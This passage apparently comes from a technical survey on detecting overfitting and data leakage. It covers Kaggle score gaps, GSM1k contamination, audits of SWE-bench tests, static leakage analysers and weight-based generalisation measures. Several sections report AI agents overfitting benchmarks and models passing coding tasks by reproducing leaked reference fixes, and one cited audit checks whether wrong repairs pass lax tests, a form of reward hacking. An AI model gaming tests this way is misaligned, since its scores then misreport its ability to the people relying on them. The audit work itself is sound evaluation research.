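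Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of these, the two scores were nearly equal across the submissions as a whole. The organisers of the other confirmed that their split had not been properly random.

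Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10%. Two more competitions showed large gaps. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other had a public test of 90 cases, where chance alone can shift an 80% score by about 8 points. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the gap among top entries was at most about 1 point, and in one of the four, private scores were higher than public ones.

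Roelofs and colleagues still found a trace of adaptive overfitting. They calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than they would be by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of entries and least common among each team's first submission, as expected if the entrants were gradually adapting to the public test. But with well over 100,000 test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

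Individual teams can overfit more. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the team at the top of the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and that the score peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data. The peak is better evidence of overfitting than the fall in rank because, as Roelofs and colleagues note, chance can reshuffle a ranking when many entries have nearly the same score.

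The Kaggle study covers competitions up to 2019, in which people searched for better models. It is weak evidence about searches as intensive as the one Bertran and colleagues gave their AI agents, which overfitted at more than a third of checkpoints. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, grades them against the private rankings because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

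### GSM1k and the problem of published questions

Kaggle keeps its test labels secret, but most language-model benchmarks are on the internet with their answers, and developers train models on text from the internet. A retest can therefore detect contamination as well as adaptive overfitting.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, retested models using a new counterpart to GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They hired people to write the new set, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems, without help from any language model. They matched it to the old set in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

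They also checked in three ways whether the new problems were harder, and found them, if anything, slightly easier. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others, given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, solved an average of 4.07 old ones or 4.36 new ones. Two early language models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

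Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. At 80% accuracy, chance error on 1,205 problems is about 2.3 points either way, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues relied instead on patterns across families of models. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time did about as well as on the old ones. If the new problems had been harder, those models' scores would have dropped too.

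The models that dropped had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination seems to be only part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned them a rather low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it with a reward model that leaked information about the solutions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but almost no gap.

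The leading models may have had no gap because they could solve the problems anyway. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old answers and can solve a share a of problems it has never seen. Its scores are then

old test: m + (1 − m)a

new test: a

and the gap is m(1 − a). With 20% of the answers memorised, a model that solves half of all new problems has a gap of 10 points. For a model that solves 95% of them the gap is 1 point, which is less than the chance error on GSM1k. A retest can thus find that a strong model's score is about right without showing that its training data were clean. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

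GSM1k's creators kept it private and promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest. Once the problems are public, later models can train on them.

### Benchmarks with dated or newly written tasks

To avoid building a new test each time, some developers keep adding tasks to an existing one and record when each task first appeared. A tester can then compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data end. LiveCodeBench does this for short programming problems. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live, both from 2025, do it for repairs to real software.

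Tasks from different months may differ in difficulty. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) mention a benchmark on which a model did better on tasks from after its cut-off, but they caution that the sample was small and that the later tasks may have been easier.

Testing two models with different training cut-offs helps show whether lower scores on newer tasks reflect harder tasks or earlier exposure to the older ones. Suppose one model's training data end in June and the other's in December. If both models score lower on tasks from July onwards, those tasks are probably harder. If the first model's score drops on tasks from July onwards and the second's only on tasks from January onwards, exposure to the earlier tasks is the better explanation. The comparison assumes that neither model can look up the newer solutions during testing.

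Writing tasks privately is slower but avoids published solutions. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers hired through Toptal designed, built and verified every task. These tasks stay fresh only until someone publishes them or uses scores on them to choose models.

### Audits of two coding benchmarks

In SWE-bench, from 2023, an agent must repair a fault in one of 12 public Python projects. The agent receives a description of the fault and the project as it was before the original repair. It succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests taken from that repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

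In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives as reasons faulty tests, which lower scores, and leaked answers, which raise them.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. For example, one test file imported a function named get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct repair that called the function something else would fail.

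The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated about eight months earlier, after checking 40 of the tasks that none of the five leading agents could solve.

OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lax would mostly be in tasks that models pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for lax tests by having a language model write deliberately wrong repairs for 49 tasks. In 14 of those tasks, at least one wrong repair passed all the tests.

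Rajan also found that 134 published entries scored on average 14 points higher on these 14 tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for human-rated difficulty. The stated margin of error of about 2 points is too narrow, because all 134 entries were tested on the same 49 tasks. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone could account for much of the difference.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. In Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the same four models led as on Verified, but with much lower scores. The conference paper, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that the best agents score below 45% on its public tasks and below 20% on tasks from private company code, compared with over 70% on Verified. As with ImageNet, the ranking at the top stayed the same while scores fell. The drop is not evidence of overfitting,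 because the designers meant the new tasks to be harder. The lower score on private code is consistent with contamination of the public tasks, but it could also mean that the private code is harder to work on.

Within eight months the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit that began with an automatic filter, which marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. This time the auditors also looked for lax tests. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

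By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 passes, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lax tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with other main faults, such as unstated requirements. The model may have guessed those requirements from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have known the original repair.

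Another revision, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, appeared in September 2026. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper on finding tests that require more than the task description does, cites it among the efforts to make these benchmarks reliable. Rechecking the tests can remove faulty tasks, but repairs that have already been published remain public.

### When the reference answer has leaked

Each SWE-bench task comes from a repair that the project's maintainers accepted. That repair passes the task's hidden tests, so an agent that reproduces it will pass too. Adding hidden tests to the same task does not help detect this, because a correct repair passes those as well. In the earlier formula for finding a fault with n tests, the share q of failing inputs is zero, so the chance of detection is zero for any n.

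The agent is overfitted because it does better on tasks with known answers than it would on new ones, even though the repair itself works on all inputs and so is not overfitted. Detecting that an agent already knew the repair requires testing it on new tasks or finding evidence of where the repair came from.

An agent can get a published answer from its training data, from material left in its working files or over a network connection. OpenAI checked for answers from training data by using one model to prompt three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task on SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce reference fixes or exact details for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. The audit establishes contamination, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce in this way or how much this raised its score.

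Testing models on new material gives a rough idea of how much overfitting has raised their scores. Rajan cites an experiment from *The SWE-bench Illusion* in which models had to name the faulty file from the problem description alone. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench and 53% of the time on projects outside it. Some of that difference may come from general familiarity with famous projects, which a programmer would also have, rather than from memorized fixes.

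A transcript can show an agent opening a page or file that contains the answer. Recall from training may leave no trace, but the model's written reasoning sometimes reveals it. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved and that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

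A repair that matches the reference is weaker evidence of memorization than a word-for-word copy of an original comment, such as the one Claude Opus 4.5 produced when questioned about one task. Brand and Denain report that 39% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, and that the reference repairs for these change five lines on average. Two programmers could easily write the same five lines independently, but coincidence is a much less likely explanation for an identical comment.

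The effects of faulty tests and leaked answers on a score can also cancel out. Suppose an agent can correctly repair 80% of new faults, but strict tests reject every correct repair on 16% of the tasks. If those tasks are of average difficulty, the agent scores 0.84 × 0.80, or about 67%. If it can also reproduce the reference answers to a random 40% of the tasks, its score rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.67, or about 80%. This matches the agent's real ability only by coincidence, and the score will keep rising as more answers leak, even if the agent gets no better at repairing software.

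## Static analysis of training and evaluation code

A researcher with only one data set usually splits it at random, trains a model on one part and tests it on the other. The test score is a fair estimate of performance on new data only if no information about the test rows reached the model beforehand. If some did, the score can be far too high. Reading the code that prepared the data often reveals this problem, but scoring more rows from the same split won't.

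### A leak in four lines

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, give an example in which there is nothing to learn. They generate 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 columns and give each row a random label, 0 or 1. No model can be right about new rows more than half the time, on average. Slightly shortened, the rest of their Python program is:

```
X_selected = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(X, y)
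X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_selected, y)
model = GradientBoostingClassifier().fit(X_train, y_train)
accuracy_score(y_test, model.predict(X_test))
```

SelectKBest keeps the 25 columns that best match the labels y, and train_test_split then sets aside a quarter of the rows for testing. The program reports an accuracy of 76%.

The mistake is selecting columns before splitting the rows. Among 10,000 columns of noise, some match the labels by chance, and the best 25 have correlations of about 0.2 or more with them, positive or negative. SelectKBest measures these correlations over all 200 rows, including the 50 that later become the test set. The pattern the model learns from the 150 training rows therefore also appears in the test rows, but it would not appear in new data.

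You can't tell from the test score that the columns were chosen before the data was split. Random guessing would get 38 or more of the 50 test rows right less than once in 1,000 tries, so 76% looks like solid evidence of skill. A fresh test set would expose the error, but the researcher would have to collect one, while someone reading the code only has to notice the order of two lines. The fix is to split the data first, choose the columns using only X_train and y_train, and keep those columns in both parts.

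### Four kinds of leakage

Choosing columns before the split is an example of preprocessing leakage. Dividing every value by the largest in the whole data set, or filling gaps with the overall average, is a milder form because the test rows affect the training data only through a maximum or a mean.

In overlap leakage, the training data contain test rows. A programmer can cause this by typing fit(X, y) instead of fit(X_train, y_train). Oversampling, which adds examples of a rare class by copying or blending existing rows, can also cause it. If oversampling happens before the split, near-copies of test rows end up in the training data.

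A feature, meaning a column the model uses to make its prediction, can also encode the answer. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Such a model does well on any test set that includes the column, but it is of little use for diagnosing a new patient, who isn't taking the drugs yet.

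Finally, a program may score several models on one test set and report the best result. Yang and colleagues call this multi-test leakage, and it can lead to adaptive overfitting.

### How an analyser follows the data

Yang and colleagues built a static analyser that looks for preprocessing leakage, overlap and repeated scoring. It works in five steps:

1. It identifies the variables that hold data sets or models, and records how each one depends on the others.
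2. It labels the operations on data sets. Replacing blanks with a fixed value treats each row separately, so it is harmless. Taking a mean or selecting columns combines many rows, so information can pass between them. A separate label marks operations that make new rows out of old ones.
3. It estimates which data sets have rows in common. Normally it assumes that the two parts of a split have none, but not if the program duplicated rows before splitting.
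4. It finds the calls that train a model, such as fit, and those that evaluate it, such as predict, and works out which data each model received.
5. It checks for three patterns. It reports overlap if a model's training and evaluation data have rows in common, and preprocessing leakage if the training data depend on an operation that combined rows from the evaluation data. It reports repeated scoring if the program reuses its evaluation data and never scores a model on data that it uses only once.

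In the four-line program, the analyser finds a path from X through SelectKBest to X_train, and another from X to X_test. SelectKBest combines rows, and X includes the rows that become X_test, so the analyser reports preprocessing leakage. After the repair, SelectKBest receives only training rows, so no path remains from the test rows to the model.

Yang and colleagues assigned the labels in step 2 by hand, using the documentation of five common Python libraries to decide which operations combine rows. The analyser therefore cannot follow data through a library that nobody has labelled. It also relies on approximations, because no tool can be right about every program. For example, if a programmer puts rows 1 to 100 in one part and everything from row 51 onwards in the other, the analyser treats the split as clean even though 50 rows are in both. Yang and colleagues accepted this because such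 mistakes are very rare.

### Leakage in public notebooks

To find out how common these leaks are, Yang and colleagues collected every Jupyter notebook in repositories dating from September 2021 on the code-sharing site GitHub. Notebooks combine code with its results, and data scientists do much of their work in them. The researchers discarded notebooks that didn't use a supported machine-learning library, which left 107,603. The analyser took about three seconds per notebook and reported at least one leak in 29.6% of them.

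| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Repeated scoring | Any leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from GitHub | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular (10 or more stars) | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

In a separate sample from two Kaggle competitions, the analyser reported preprocessing leakage in about 56% of notebooks. Entrants had the unlabelled test rows and often combined these rows with the training rows before preprocessing.

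To check the analyser's accuracy, one researcher searched 100 random GitHub notebooks for leaks by hand, and consulted a trained data scientist wherever the result differed from the analyser's. The analyser could process 94 of them. It reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real, a precision of 97.6%. It missed 19 others, so its recall (sensitivity) was 40 out of 59, or 67.8%. Six of the misses involved unsupported libraries, and three involved models saved to or loaded from a file.

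Yang and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 92.9%, but a tool that never reported a leak would have been right about 79% of the time on the 282 possible leaks they counted, three per notebook. The true recall may also be below 67.8%, because a leak that both the researcher and the analyser missed would not be counted. The researchers found leaks by hand in 40 of the 100 notebooks, so the 29.6% figure is probably an underestimate.

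These leaks are hard for a person to spot. The operation that caused a preprocessing leak was on average 293 lines away from where the program used the training data. The researcher's own labels were wrong in seven of the 100 notebooks.

A warning shows how test information could reach the model, but not how much any leak raised the score. Measuring that requires correcting the program and running it again. When Yang and colleagues reran some notebooks without the leak, accuracy often changed very little or not at all, but in the random-data example, the same kind of leak added about 26 points.

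### Later tools and language models

Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban (2024) aimed to verify that a program has no leaks, using a stricter technique called abstract interpretation that covers every way the program could run. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) reports a precision of 93% for their tool. Other developers have focused on making Yang and colleagues' analyser easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (2025) adds it to the code editor PyCharm. In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted it for notebooks in Visual Studio Code, where the user can apply a rule-based repair or ask a language model for one. They did not remeasure its detection accuracy.

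Their rule-based repair for repeated scoring inserts a call to `load_test_data`, a function the user has to write. Moving a line of code can fix preprocessing leakage, but a test set that has already guided a choice has to be replaced with new data, which a code edit can't supply.

Language models now write many of these programs. *ML2B* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning code written by language models, includes a static check of 2,520 submissions, which flagged fewer than 10% of them. In 114 cases the warning was false, for example because it concerned a function that never handled the prediction data. That left about 4% of submissions with a possible leak. Roughly half the warnings were therefore false, compared with one in 41 for Yang and colleagues. High precision on notebooks written by people evidently does not guarantee high precision on other code.

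A language model can also check code for leakage. *MLE-STAR* (2025), an AI agent that builds machine-learning models, has a separate checker that extracts the data-preparation code from each script, looks for leakage and rewrites that code if necessary before the script runs. The checker doesn't have to read long scripts, but it may miss leaks elsewhere, such as repeated scoring. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025) compares prompting a language model with a few examples to two methods that train a detector on labelled code. Labelled code is scarce. Yang and colleagues knew of no existing collection, so they labelled their own.

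*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* proposes preventing leaks instead of searching for them, by having the software reject any leaking operation that a program tries to run. It argues that language models produce programs faster than people can review them. The method protects only the operations that the software covers, and does not prevent contamination of a language model's own training data.

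### Leakage in published science

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews in which researchers had reported such errors in their own fields. By 2023 they had found 22 reviews, which covered 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* still used that count in March 2026.

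The largest entry is a review of machine learning in law, which found faults in 156 of 171 papers. The total does not show how common leakage is in science, because Kapoor and Narayanan included whatever reviews they could find. They consider the total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan read the code in one field, the prediction of civil wars. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks. They were also the only four to claim that complex methods, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), predicted better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), an early draft of the study,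 that nobody could have inferred the leaks from the text of the papers.

Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) had a test set in which more than 95% of the values were missing. They filled the gaps with a program that used both the training data and the test labels, which record whether a war broke out, so the filled-in values contained information about the answer. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused another data set whose gaps Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled, and only then split it into training and test sets. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) let their models use columns that encoded the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress according to another data set.

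Kapoor and Narayanan corrected each leak and reran the analyses. The table gives the best score for each type of method, from the study's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). For the first three papers, the score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen war case above a randomly chosen peace case, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last paper, the score is accuracy.

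| Paper | Complex method, as published | Logistic regression, as published | Complex method, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The advantage of the complex methods disappeared or shrank to almost nothing. On Kaufman and colleagues' data, predicting the same outcome as the year before was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than either method.

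The leaks had favoured the complex methods because the filled-in values for peaceful cases fell within a narrow range. A random forest can learn such a range, whereas logistic regression can only learn that war becomes steadily more or less likely as a value rises. Leakage can therefore change which method appears best, as well as raise all the scores.

Part of the drop from 0.94 to 0.64 may come from a change in the gap-filling program rather than from removing the leak. In Muchlinski and colleagues' test set, 70 of the 90 variables had no values. The original program could not fill these gaps without the training data, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to use a different one. They got cleaner evidence of the leak's effect from a simulation. They created 2,000 cases with one informative variable, deleted some of its values and filled the gaps in the training and test data together. The more values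 they deleted, the higher the reported accuracy rose, although the data contained less real information.

Two earlier critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' paper, one of them by Wang, missed the leak even though the code was available. The leak was still there after Muchlinski and colleagues revised the code in response.

### Leaks that the code does not show

An analyser that read only Wang's program would not have flagged the filled-in values, because the program loads a finished data set and then splits it. The gaps had been filled earlier, and Muchlinski and colleagues had not published the code for that step. Kapoor and Narayanan found a clue in the data. When they plotted one variable, agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy, the filled-in values for war and peace did not overlap at all, while the original values overlapped considerably.

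Duplicates in the original data are also invisible in the code. If a file contains the same patient twice, a random split may put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Software can find identical rows by comparing the data. Two different pictures of one patient's tissue are harder to match, unless the file identifies the patient.

Other leaks depend on what the data mean. A random split is fine for unrelated photographs, but if the aim is to predict the future from yearly records, it lets the model train on later years than some of those in the test. Nothing in the code distinguishes a column of blood-pressure drugs from a column of ages. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about their data and methods, including why each feature is legitimate. They found that the answers would have exposed the leaks in all four civil-war papers. A reviewer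 still needs the code and data to check that the answers are true.

The analyser also checks only the final version of a notebook. If somebody edits and reruns a cell 50 times, the notebook may contain only one evaluation. The analyser can also give false warnings, because it flags a notebook that compares several models on the same data even if the researcher has a separate test set elsewhere. Anyone can evade the analyser by saving the data to a file and loading it again, which stops it from tracing the data.

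Static analysis can miss how the spam filter's cut-off of 0.37 was chosen in the same way. An analyser can detect that the developer scored many cut-offs on the 200 labelled messages if the notebook still contains the loop that scored them, but not if the developer has deleted the loop and kept only the number.

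## Inspecting a model's weights and activations

The spam filter's cut-off was one fitted number, and nobody could tell from it alone how well it would work on new mail. A neural network has thousands to billions of fitted numbers, called weights, and computes many more, called activations, for every input. If overfitting left a recognisable trace in the weights or activations, an inspector could find it without collecting new test cases.

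### The same network with true and random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones, keeping the training settings the same. The table gives the results without regularisation (techniques meant to limit overfitting). In every run, the network's output matched the given label for more than 99% of the training pictures.

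| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

The two runs in each row share an architecture and a parameter count, so any formula based only on these gives both runs the same result. The parameter count does show that memorisation is possible. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is 2 × 50,000 + 3,072, or 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number in each of these networks.

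The experiment with random labels counts against the idea that large networks can in practice represent only fairly simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks limited to such rules would have failed to fit the random labels, and their training error would have been high.

A reviewer who finds regularisation in the training script still cannot tell whether the model has overfitted. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. But on ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted about 90% of more than a million random labels with regularisation on, and 95.2% without it.

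As a model gains parameters, its test error may fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, so a larger network does not always overfit more. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. The peak usually comes where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example.

Linear regression shows how this happens. Suppose there are n training cases and p parameters, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². If several solutions fit the data perfectly, the method picks the one with the smallest weights. On average, the noise in the training labels then adds this much to the squared error on new cases:

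fewer parameters than cases: σ²p / (n − p − 1)

more parameters than cases: σ²n / (p − n − 1)

With 100 cases, noise adds an error of about 1.0σ² for 50 parameters, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110 and 0.1σ² for 1,000. Near 100 parameters, the model has almost no choice of solution, and fitting the noise takes very large weights. With 1,000, it can fit the noise using many small weights. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much error noise adds. The total error also includes what the model gets wrong about the real pattern, so adding parameters does not always reduce it.

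### Norms, margins and sharpness

The two Inception networks have different weights, so a formula that uses the weights could in principle distinguish them. Researchers have proposed dozens of these formulas, called complexity measures, which can use the training data but not held-out data.

The simplest measure is a norm, such as the square root of the sum of all squared weights, based on the idea that memorising noise takes larger weights. A layer's spectral norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input, and some theoretical limits on the gap between training and test error multiply these factors over all layers. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other, so a wide margin means the network was far from choosing a different answer. Sharpness describes how easily changes to the weights raise the training error. One version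 finds the largest change that keeps the training error at or below 10%, and counts a network as sharp if that change is small.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven training settings, including depth, width and learning rate. For each of the 2,187 combinations, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 to nearly the same low training loss. Repeats and a second data set of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

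A good measure should be higher for whichever of two networks has the larger gap. The researchers scored this with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A measure's score is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for guessing and −1 for an exactly reversed ranking. A measure can score well by tracking only one setting. For example, one that detected only a network's depth and otherwise guessed would reach 0.362. The researchers therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results, which lowers that measure's score to 0.11.

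| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm (adds up the weights along all routes through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Limit based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap with a random error of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |
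| True gap with a random error of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 |

The last two rows can be compared with held-out testing. For a network that is right 85% of the time, the standard error is 5 points when it is tested on about 50 new pictures and 2 points when it is tested on about 320. So over all pairs, the sharpness measure ranked the networks slightly better than a test on 50 new pictures would have. When only one setting changed, it did about as well as a test on 320. The measure is useful if new data are very scarce, but labelling a few hundred pictures is seldom difficult.

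The limit based on spectral norms put about three-quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. This does not contradict the mathematical proof that the gap cannot exceed the limit. Almost all such limits are above 100% for networks of this kind, and a limit that high can rise while the true gap shrinks. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, usually reduced the gap but increased the norms.

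Average results can also hide failures in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports 1.6 million ranking tests of 24 measures. Every measure had at least one experimental setting where it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization. Some were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings on the house-number data, but none was reliable on both data sets tested. *Position* (2025) still calls many of these measures fragile.

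A formula for detecting overfitting can overfit to the networks its inventors tried it on. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe a contest designed with this in mind. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which was supposed to be higher for networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. They could download two collections of networks to try it on and saw public scores for two more. Scores on four hidden collections, which included networks trained on pictures of flowers, pets and clothing, decided the winners. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data, but two with the same architecture and regularisation could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

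The organisers scored each program on how much its ordering of two networks revealed about their generalisation gaps beyond what some of the training settings already revealed. A program that only detected depth would therefore gain nothing once the depth was known. The contest's report, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021), covers the three best solutions and the entries' common failure modes.

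### Why a theoretical limit can be far too high

Many limits on the gap rely on uniform convergence, which means that with high probability the sample score is close to the population score for every system in some class at once. The correction for k candidates and the Occam bound work this way. Shrinking the class to the networks that training actually produces might give a useful limit for neural networks.

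*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases in which uniform bounds on the gap between training and test error fail, even when they cover only classifiers that gradient descent produces and whose test error is below some small ε. The best possible bound is still greater than 1 − ε, or nearly 100 percentage points.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each picture has one informative feature and thousands of features that are pure noise. Training gives weight to the informative feature but also stores a trace of each training picture's noise. These traces are unrelated to the noise in a new picture, so their effects nearly cancel out and the classifier is usually right.

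Reversing the noise in every training picture, while keeping the informative feature and the label, gives a mirrored training set that was just as likely to occur as the real one. The classifier's stored traces of the original noise now count against the correct label, and if they outweigh the informative feature, the classifier gets the whole mirrored set wrong. Likewise, a classifier trained on the mirrored set would fail on the real training set, although it too would do well on new pictures. A uniform limit has to cover both classifiers, so it must allow for a very large gap, even though neither classifier has one on its own training data.

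*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not contradict the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability concerns a whole class of possible data distributions, while their result concerns one algorithm and one distribution. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), uniform convergence may still work if the training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Another way to avoid the problem is to prove guarantees for a compressed version of a network, although these do not cover the original.

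### Judging a network by its weight matrices alone

People who download a trained network often have neither its training data nor its test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tried to judge such networks from their weights. Their tool, WeightWatcher, examines each layer as follows:

1. It takes the layer's weight matrix W, with N rows, and computes WᵀW / N.
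2. It finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which describe how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions.
3. It makes a histogram of the eigenvalues and fits the upper part to a power law, λ^(−α).

In a matrix of independent random numbers, the eigenvalues stay within a narrow range. Training produces some much larger eigenvalues, which give the histogram a long tail and a smaller α. Martin and colleagues expect an α of about 2 to 4 in well-trained layers and treat values far above 6 as a warning. To compare whole networks, they average α × log λ_max over the layers, where λ_max is the layer's largest eigenvalue.

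They compared this average with published test accuracies. Among 19 versions of ResNet, an image classifier, lower values went with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.89 in absolute value). Two simpler norms reached 0.79. In three smaller series of four to six networks, the correlation was at least 0.93. However, in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the deepest network was the most accurate and the shallowest the least accurate, so counting layers would also have identified the best and worst networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing one setting at a time.

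Martin and colleagues also compared OpenAI's first GPT model with GPT2-small, which has the same number of layers but was trained on more and better text. The older model had smaller norms, which would wrongly make it look better. The fitted α ranked the two correctly, reaching 12 in some layers of the older model but staying at or below 6 in GPT2-small. Among the larger GPT-2 models, the average α hardly varied, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 in order of size.

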